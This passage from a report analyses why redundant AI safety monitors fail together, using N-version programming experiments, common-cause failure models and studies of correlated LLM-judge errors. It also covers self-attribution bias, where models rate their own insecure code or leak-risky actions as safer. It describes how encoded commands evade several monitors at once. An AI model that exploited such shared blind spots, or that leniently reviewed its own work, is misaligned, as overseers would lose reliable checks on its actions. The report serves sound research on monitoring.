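| Ten, any-alarm rule | almost 0 | 5.00% | 0.04% |
| Three, majority rule | 2.67% | 5.69% | 10.1% |

In the last column, ten monitors under the any-alarm rule catch nearly every bad action, but a majority vote of three does slightly worse than a single monitor, because all the misses are on actions that each monitor is more likely to miss than catch. A developer would have to run three or more monitors on the same bad actions and count how many miss each one to tell the two populations apart.

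### When two methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams deliberately work in different ways, for example by using different programming languages or test procedures. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the same derivation gives

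P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here a covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two deliberately different versions could fail together less often than independence predicts.

The worked example shows how much this could matter. Monitors A and B each have a blind spot, the 5% of bad actions that the monitor always misses. Each monitor misses any other bad action with probability 5%. Only the overlap between the two blind spots varies.

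| Share of A's blind spot that B also has | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All of it | 5.24% |
| Half | 2.98% |
| One twentieth | 0.95% |
| None | 0.73% |

Each monitor misses 9.75% of actions on its own in every row. If the blind spots overlap by one twentieth, as they would by chance, the pair performs the same as two independent monitors. With no overlap, the pair does better than independent monitors would, because each monitor catches 95% of the actions in the other's blind spot.

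Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they describe as rather contrived. The negative result came from 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than an ordinary software project would produce. This correlation is easier to measure for LLM judges, because a developer can cheaply run dozens of them on the same actions.

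A weaker result holds whatever the sign of the covariance. A mixed pair never has a higher joint failure rate than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, which follows from expanding (θ_A − θ_B)², since its average cannot be negative. If the two methods are equally good and equally uneven across inputs, mixing them cannot raise the joint failure rate. But if B is much less reliable than A, a mixed pair can be worse than two versions built by method A. The best pair may consist of two methods that are individually worse than A and B but overlap less in the inputs they fail on.

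Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to spread a limited number of methods over more versions in systems that fail only if every version fails, as under the any-alarm rule. With five versions and three methods, all else equal, it is better to split the versions 2-2-1 among the methods than 3-1-1.

They found no comparably simple rule for a majority of three, where differences between versions can make the result less reliable. For example, the three components in the previous section that always erred in pairs gave a wrong majority 15% of the time, while three identical copies would have been wrong only 10% of the time. Under the any-alarm rule, however, those three components would never all miss a bad action, because one of them is always right.

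### The beta factor

Safety engineers had already faced the same problem with hardware. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, includes a fault tree for two pressure sensors that share one connection to a pipe. Neither sensor detects high pressure if solids plug that connection or if someone miscalibrates both sensors. Engineers call such events common-cause failures and often estimate their effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975.

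Let *Q* be the probability that a component fails. The model assumes that a fraction β of its failures come from causes that disable every component in the group, while the remaining failures are independent. Two components then fail together with probability

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

If each component's failure probability *Q* is 1% and the fraction β of failures with a common cause is 10%, the probability that two components fail together is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. If failures were independent, it would be 0.01%. Adding a third component lowers the total only to 0.10007%, because the 0.1% from common causes remains. Redundancy can therefore reduce the failure probability by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten here.

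Changing the voting rule does not reduce common-cause failures either. Rausand and Lundteigen show that the common-cause term is the same whether the system needs one working component out of two or two out of three.

Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a guide for analysts of nuclear plants, notes that in operating records, common-cause events sometimes leave part of a group of components working. A model that assumes these events always disable the whole group is reasonably accurate for up to three or four components but too pessimistic for larger groups. For those, the guide recommends models with separate parameters for two, three or more components failing together.

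Estimates of β often rest on judgement. The standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, staff training and differences in design. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make the decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

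The monitors in the worked example have a β of about 51%, far outside those ranges. Each monitor has a miss rate of 9.75%, and 5 percentage points of that come from actions that every monitor misses. With this β, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 5.23% for two monitors, compared with the 5.24% calculated earlier. The formula's result is slightly lower because it spreads the ordinary misses over all actions, including those that every monitor misses. With a β of 10%, the top of the standard's range, the same two monitors would jointly miss only 1.7%. By the same formula, the two LLM judges in Yang's test would have a β of about 46%.

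*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) connects the work on hardware failures with the work on software failures. Hardware components fail together when their failure probability varies with the environment, just as programs fail together when difficulty varies with the input. For example, a hot room can raise the failure probability of every pump in it. The beta-factor model roughly corresponds to a difficulty function with two values, 100% when the common cause is present and some constant otherwise.

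### Shared difficulty without a shared mechanism

Two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes, so a joint failure may not have a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, such as a calibration error, and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it, such as having the same maintenance staff. The derivation from Eckhardt and Lee shows that programs can fail together without any coupling between them.

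The encoded deletion command from the opening section matches none of a rule layer's patterns. An LLM judge might miss the deletion because it decodes the script wrongly, and a person might approve the command because the encoded text is unreadable. The three monitors share no code and make different mistakes, so correcting the judge's decoding error would not help the other two. They can still all fail on this command because the encoding makes it hard for each of them to assess.

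In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from the specification that Knight and Leveson used. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous. An ambiguous sentence can lead separate developers to the same misreading, while a hard calculation can lead them to make different mistakes on the same input.

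Components can also share a fault without failing the same tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. They inspected the code by hand and found that programs that failed different sets of tests often contained the same fault. A small test set could likewise fail to show that two monitors have the same weakness.

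Nogueira and colleagues also analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, because mixing easy and hard tests can by itself make failures overlap. The same effect appears in the worked example. The monitors' misses are independent on the 95% of bad actions that a monitor can catch, but the correlation between any two monitors' misses is 0.49 over all bad actions.

A given overlap in misses produces the same joint miss rate whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If two judges miss the same actions because both run on the same model, replacing one with a judge built on another model may help. If the actions are hard to judge because the record does not show what a script will do, a judge from another maker is unlikely to help. A developer would have to give one monitor better evidence, for example by running the script in an isolated test environment first, or make the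 actions easier to judge by refusing encoded scripts.

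## How much did voting gain in the N-version programming experiments?

The difficulty model predicts that separately written programs will tend to fail together, but not how often real programs do so or how much voting among them still helps. Researchers have measured both, first with student programmers in the 1980s and recently with AI coding agents. Voting reduced failures in all of these experiments, by between a quarter and more than nine tenths, but more failures remained than if the programs had failed independently.

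In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, or voting among separately written programs, as a software counterpart to voting in hardware. The method relies on what Avizienis called a "fundamental conjecture", that programmers who work independently will rarely make errors that coincide. He also hoped the method would save money, because versions that skipped much of the usual testing might still form a reliable system. Some early experiments could not test the conjecture because the experimenters counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, which hid any error the two shared.

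### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, designed an experiment to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Counting intermediate results, it returns 241 yes-or-no values.

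Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 values differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

Six programs never failed. The others failed between 2 and 9,656 times, and the average over all 27 was 702 failures per million inputs. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on an input is

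1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − *p*ⱼ),

where the second term is the probability that none fails and the third the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of those inputs, and on two inputs eight of the 27 failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

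Students working 3,000 miles apart wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. A shared mistake doesn't always do much harm to a vote, however. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline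 cases when precision is limited. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail together on only eight inputs.

### The gain from a vote of three

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the same data to calculate how often a majority vote would have failed for every possible group of three programs. The average was 37 failures per million, about 95% lower than the rate for a single program.

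If three programs each failed independently at the average rate *p*, the majority would be wrong with a probability of about 3*p*², or 1.5 in a million. A developer who relied on that calculation would have seen 25 times as many failures as expected.

Voting may therefore still help when versions do not fail independently, but nobody can work out the system's reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates. Knight and Leveson advised against using N-version programming where lives depend on it until more evidence was available. They also wrote that using more versions might achieve the required reliability, provided that engineers predicted that reliability with a model that allows for joint failures.

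Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for half of the failures. Without it, the average program failed about 350 times in a million and a majority of three failed about 32 times, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 11 instead of 19. As Littlewood and colleagues removed the next-worst programs one at a time, the factor first fell to 7 and later rose as high as 92.

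*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991) reports a NASA experiment in which researchers ran each of 20 programs on about 900,000 inputs, some with simulated sensor failures. From these data, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of between 2 and 64, depending on the state of the sensors. The factor was at most 5 in the four states where single programs failed least often, and at least 12 in the other two. In Knight and Leveson's data, however, the gain tended to be larger among the better programs. A developer therefore cannot apply one project's factor to another, or assume that voting will help more as the programs improve.

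### The dispute over the 1986 result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Most of the objections concerned method. The critics described the programs as classroom work, written without a prescribed development process and accepted after only 200 tests. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. The average failure rate in one of Kelly's experiments was 27%, though Knight and Leveson allowed that he might have chosen difficult inputs.

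The critics also had a rival result from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But a voter compares only the programs' outputs, and Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input and that the Los Angeles group had published no test of whether failures coincided. They also argued that the experiment's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had little room to differ.

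Joseph objected to the definition of failure because, when two of three programs give different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system at least does not act on a false result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when it needs one. When they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values, the results did not change.

The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. NASA's programmers followed a process close to the one the critics recommended, and the NASA researchers, including Kelly, also found that failures were not independent. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. All of these experiments relied on students. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines and the Pascal program from Los Angeles had 1,288, while by their own standard even a medium-sized program has at least 50,000. The results are therefore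 weak evidence about professional teams working on large systems. Nobody had run a controlled comparison to test whether a stricter process reduces joint failures.

### The repetition with coding agents

Coding agents make such an experiment easy to repeat. Ron and colleagues repeated it with five agent systems running 23 models in total, asking for one program per model in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of those programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times as many as expected if the programs failed independently.

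The average program failed on 387.44 inputs in a million. A majority vote of three programs, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups, failed on 130.99, so voting removed two thirds of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, each with the average probability p, the vote would have failed with probability of about 3p², or about half a failure per million inputs. The actual rate was almost 300 times higher.

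A single mistake accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the possible groups of three, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18 programs and get all 419 inputs wrong. Another 46 groups contain two programs that fail together on ten other inputs. That leaves 11,844 groups that never fail, exactly the number Ron and colleagues report. A group chosen at random thus has a 31% chance of failing on the 419 inputs, and otherwise almost always makes no errors.

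As in 1986, much of the average gain came from outvoting one bad program, which here accounted for 56% of all failures. Without it, the average would be 173 failures per million for one program and about 123 for a vote of three, a reduction of less than a third. More testing could have found that program without voting. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 2,000. The shared mistake is much harder to catch this way, because a program that has it would pass 2,000 tests about 43% of the time.

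Using different languages or agent systems did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, compared with 34 of the 52 from the same system. The choice of system had more effect on whether a program failed at all, and none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Because each system ran its own set of models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the system.

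The shared mistake affected two of the fifteen conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly conclude that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

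Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one seems to come more from a hard calculation than from an unclear instruction. They did find two other conditions that leave unclear which of two complementary angles a program should compare with a threshold. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers at the limited precision the specification requires. Some programs written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they thought none of the shared faults they examined came from unclear wording. A clearer specification would probably have removed only a small part of the overlap in either experiment.

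### The share of the possible gain

Nogueira and colleagues largely avoided ambiguity by using 224 programming contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. The twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded any program that failed three basic tests and formed groups of three or five from the rest. They counted a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed all of that problem's tests.

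Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Such a small rise could mean that the programs shared their failures, or only that they had few failures left to remove. To tell these apart, Nogueira and colleagues calculated what they call redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program).

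The ratio divides what voting gained by what it would have gained if the programs had failed independently. The calculation for the independent case starts with the share of tests that each program passes, uses those shares to find the probability that a majority passes any one test, and multiplies that probability across all the tests for the problem.

Suppose three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. If their failures were independent, their majority vote would pass any one test with probability 97.2% and all 20 with probability 0.972²⁰, or 57%. No program passes all 20 alone, so if a quarter of such groups actually do so by voting, voting has achieved 0.25/0.57, or 44%, of the gain that independence allows. Nogueira and colleagues sum the gains over many groups before dividing, because the fraction is meaningless for a group with no room to improve.

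They measured 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Using five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. By that measure, it would have risen to roughly 0.95 if the versions had failed independently. The next table compares groups that shared a model, language or prompt style with groups that mixed them.

| What the group shares or mixes | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
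|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made the largest difference, even though groups of five from a single model had higher absolute reliability (0.94, against 0.91 for mixed groups). That comparison is misleading because more programs from the strongest models passed the basic tests, so those models dominate the single-model groups.

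The result also depends on which models are combined. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five versions, while one pair of weak models did worse with a vote of five than its members did alone. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98, though the best pair reached 0.97. The study left out the largest models of its time, and the stronger models it included had more distinctive failures, so the failures of newer models might overlap less.

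Voting among language models that answer questions directly has the same weakness. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that majority voting among three models outscored the best member in only 10% of groups. The figure rose to 19% when the researchers picked the best member on half of the questions and compared scores on the other half. Yet in every group, at least one other member correctly answered questions that the best member got wrong. A majority vote loses such a correct answer whenever the other two members agree on a wrong one.

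### From programs to monitors

A developer who commissions two monitors from separate makers is in the same position as the engineers in these experiments, and has to run both monitors on the same bad actions to find out how often they miss the same ones. But the sizes of the effects in the experiments do not carry over directly to AI monitors.

One reason is that programs in these experiments failed far less often than monitors do. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs can fail together up to 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. For two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions, the limit is ten times. A smaller factor can still mean more joint failures. Overlapping errors added about 41 joint misses per 1,000 bad actions for the two LLM judges in Yang's test, compared with about 12 joint failures per million inputs for an average pair of programs in the 1986 data.

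A monitor can also fall back on a safe default, such as stopping the action. Programs that steer a missile interceptor have to produce an answer, so their designers need a majority. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that used a safe default with only two programs. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the slats and flaps disconnected if its two programs disagreed for too long, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement switched the signals to red. Both systems resemble the any-alarm rule, and they act on a wrong answer only if both programs are wrong. The table compares this arrangement with a vote of three, using rates calculated from the published counts.

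| Failures per million inputs | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if independent | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 13 | 57 |
| Two programs, both wrong, if independent | 0.5 | 0.15 |

In both experiments, two programs were both wrong less than half as often as a majority of three was wrong. But a system that uses two programs has to stop whenever they disagree, and an average pair of the 1986 programs would disagree on about 1,400 inputs in a million. With monitors, most of the extra stops would be false alarms if bad actions are rare.

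The figures for two programs may be too pessimistic about software, because two programs that are both wrong may differ in some of their 241 values, and a voter that compares those values would detect the difference. Two monitors that both miss a bad action return the same verdict, "approve", so comparing their verdicts cannot reveal the error. Joseph's objection that wrong answers must also match to get past a voter therefore does not apply to such monitors.

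The experimenters also drew their inputs at random. About one random input in 2,400 triggers the circle mistake in the 2026 programs, but someone who knew about the mistake could trigger it every time.

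## Do the errors of learned monitors behave like random faults?

Each program in those experiments always gave the same output for the same input, so running it twice could never correct a mistake. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so an LLM judge may block a command on one run and approve it on the next. Some of its errors therefore resemble the random faults in von Neumann's gates, but others recur however many times the judge checks the same command.

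### Sampling noise and stable errors

When the same judge receives the same input repeatedly, sampling noise is error that appears on some runs and not others, while a stable error recurs on every run. Many errors fall between the two. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function covers the whole range if θ(*x*) is redefined as the share of runs, rather than programs, that miss action *x*. A majority vote over several runs then helps only on actions where θ is below 50%.

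A developer can estimate the joint miss rate of two copies, E[θ²], by running the judge twice on known bad actions and counting how often it misses the same action both times. The test should use the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) as the deployed monitor. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so nearly every error becomes stable.

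Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted stable errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. They asked each model trivia and science questions at a temperature of zero. Whenever the answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and if all 16 meant the same thing, they classed the error as self-consistent. The test is so strict that an error that recurs on 90% of runs would pass it only about a fifth of the time, even though a majority vote could not remove that error.

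Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Voting among copies can therefore correct a smaller share of mistakes as models grow.

Stable errors are also hard to detect. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat varied answers as a warning. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, this method scored 0.88 at detecting one Llama model's inconsistent errors on the science questions and 0.46 at detecting its stable ones. Agreement between two copies of a judge is falsely reassuring in the same way when both make the same stable error and approve an action they should reject.

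A different model may help more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Monitors would probably share errors more often, because a monitor can miss a bad action only by approving it, whereas a trivia question has many possible wrong answers. Llama may have given different wrong answers to some of the remaining questions.

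Newer measurements suggest that reasoning makes errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models with their reasoning mode switched on and off and nothing else changed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, a result that chance alone would produce about once in 1,000 times. This reduced accuracy less than the matching rates suggest, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which varied answers could affect the outcome.

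Copies can also share errors because they share settings. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together when one model answered each question independently. The tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A developer can avoid this by giving each copy its own seed and examples.

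### A million steps without an error

Copies of one model can work extremely well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 errors in a single pass.

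They first cut the task into the smallest possible steps. Each call to the model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position, so no call required tracking a long history.

They then voted on every step. The system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

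*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three votes, about one step in a billion goes wrong, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. With an error rate of 1%, a lead of three would leave about one error in the million steps, and a lead of four would cut the chance of any error to about 1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the formula is useful only if *p* is above one half.

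The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to raise the average error rate much, but they made errors coincide. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire puzzle. This happened much more often when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding such answers removed many of these coincidences.

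The system finished the puzzle without a mistake, though one step needed 18 rounds of voting. In a separate test, two runs over the same 10,000 steps never failed on the same step. At an error rate of 0.1%, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test rules out a large share of errors recurring on the same steps, but not a small share.

This setup comes close to von Neumann's conditions. Every step has one right answer, and ordinary code can compare the votes. Voting after each step gives the next call a correct position to start from. Lyons and Vanderkulk divided their computer into many small modules for the same reason.

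A safety check is harder to divide. A developer could check separately whether a command deletes a storage volume and whether the user named that volume, but deciding whether the user's words amount to consent may remain a single difficult judgement. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy for the puzzle, and they leave open how well the method works when a model has to find its own strategy. Discarding suspect answers is easier to apply to monitors. The system can treat an overlong or malformed verdict as no verdict, then ask again or stop the action.

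### What different models have in common

If a copy repeats stable errors, the obvious alternative is a judge built on another model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models to see how much they differ. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

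These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give a joint miss rate. The results show that different models often make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues tested which features of a pair of models predict this.

Sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard, the only one where the researchers could identify it. The researchers also estimate that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 5 points more often on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points on the smaller one.

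Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides the remainder by its largest possible value. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers.

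Later studies measured the correlation between judges' errors, which leads more directly to a joint miss rate. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of bad actions and their errors have correlation φ, both miss

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied, contradicted or left open the second. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a few of the errors may be defensible readings, but the overlap was only slightly smaller on items where at least 80% of the people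 agreed.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)φ), by which the nine judges here count as 2.2 votes. Adding more judges cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product data and gets 2.6 votes, though that panel still beat each of its members. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not the joint miss rate of the whole panel.

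The errors of the strongest recent judges overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote lowered the error rate from about 8% to 6.7%. With independent errors, it would have fallen to about 2%.

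The table uses these correlations to show how often two monitors would both miss the same bad action if each missed 10% of bad actions. It includes the correlation of 0.43 implied by the miss rates of the two LLM judges in Yang's test.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.8% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
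| Average pair of nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Two judges on agent actions (Yang) | 0.43 | 4.9% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical verdicts | 1 | 10% |

Only Yang's judges reviewed agents' actions, and the correlation may change with the task and the error rate. Still, in each of these studies a second judge would catch between 40% and 72% of the first one's misses, rather than the 90% expected if their errors were independent.

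### Where the overlap comes from

Changing the provider sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hardly at all. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation fell from 0.53 within a family to 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, it fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found practically the same correlation among leading judges from different providers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

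Using a different architecture may not be enough either. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, an alternative design, may add little diversity.

Shared training data is a plausible cause of correlated errors, but the evidence is indirect because developers rarely publish their data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% contained vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors, which Ghanem attributes to the public code they learned from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping data as one reason why the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures overstate the similarity. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which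 is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether tuning makes models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly among models tuned to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune three small models as judges, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

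Accurate models' errors may overlap because only the hard questions are left for them to get wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how difficult each item was for the small open models, and the correlation between leading judges barely changed. This does not settle the cause, because the items that are hard for strong models may not be the ones that are hard for weak models.

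The results do suggest using a small open judge as the second monitor, since its errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading judges. The six leading judges were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. Given these figures, a leading judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with 5.5% for two leading judges. The small judge would therefore catch slightly more of the first judge's misses than a second leading judge would. Under the any-alarm rule, though, a monitor that wrongly objects to a third of acceptable actions would be unusable in most systems.

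### Monitors that go easy on their own model

A monitor can also share weaknesses with the agent it watches. The simplest case is an agent that reviews its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same action in two ways. In one, they presented the action in a new conversation for the model to assess. In the other, they presented it as the model's own earlier output, then asked the model how risky or correct it was.

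The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, researchers planted comments in a codebase that led the model to write insecure code. The model was then five times as likely to approve the code when it reviewed it as its own. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaks of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one.

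The bias was stronger for bad work than for good work. The model rated a correct code patch above an incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to depend on the structure of the conversation.

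Starting a new conversation for the review largely avoids this problem, but ordinary tests can miss it. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's code into the conversation as if the monitor had written it, the monitor's ratings were as good as in a new conversation. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent only on prepared examples would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own work.

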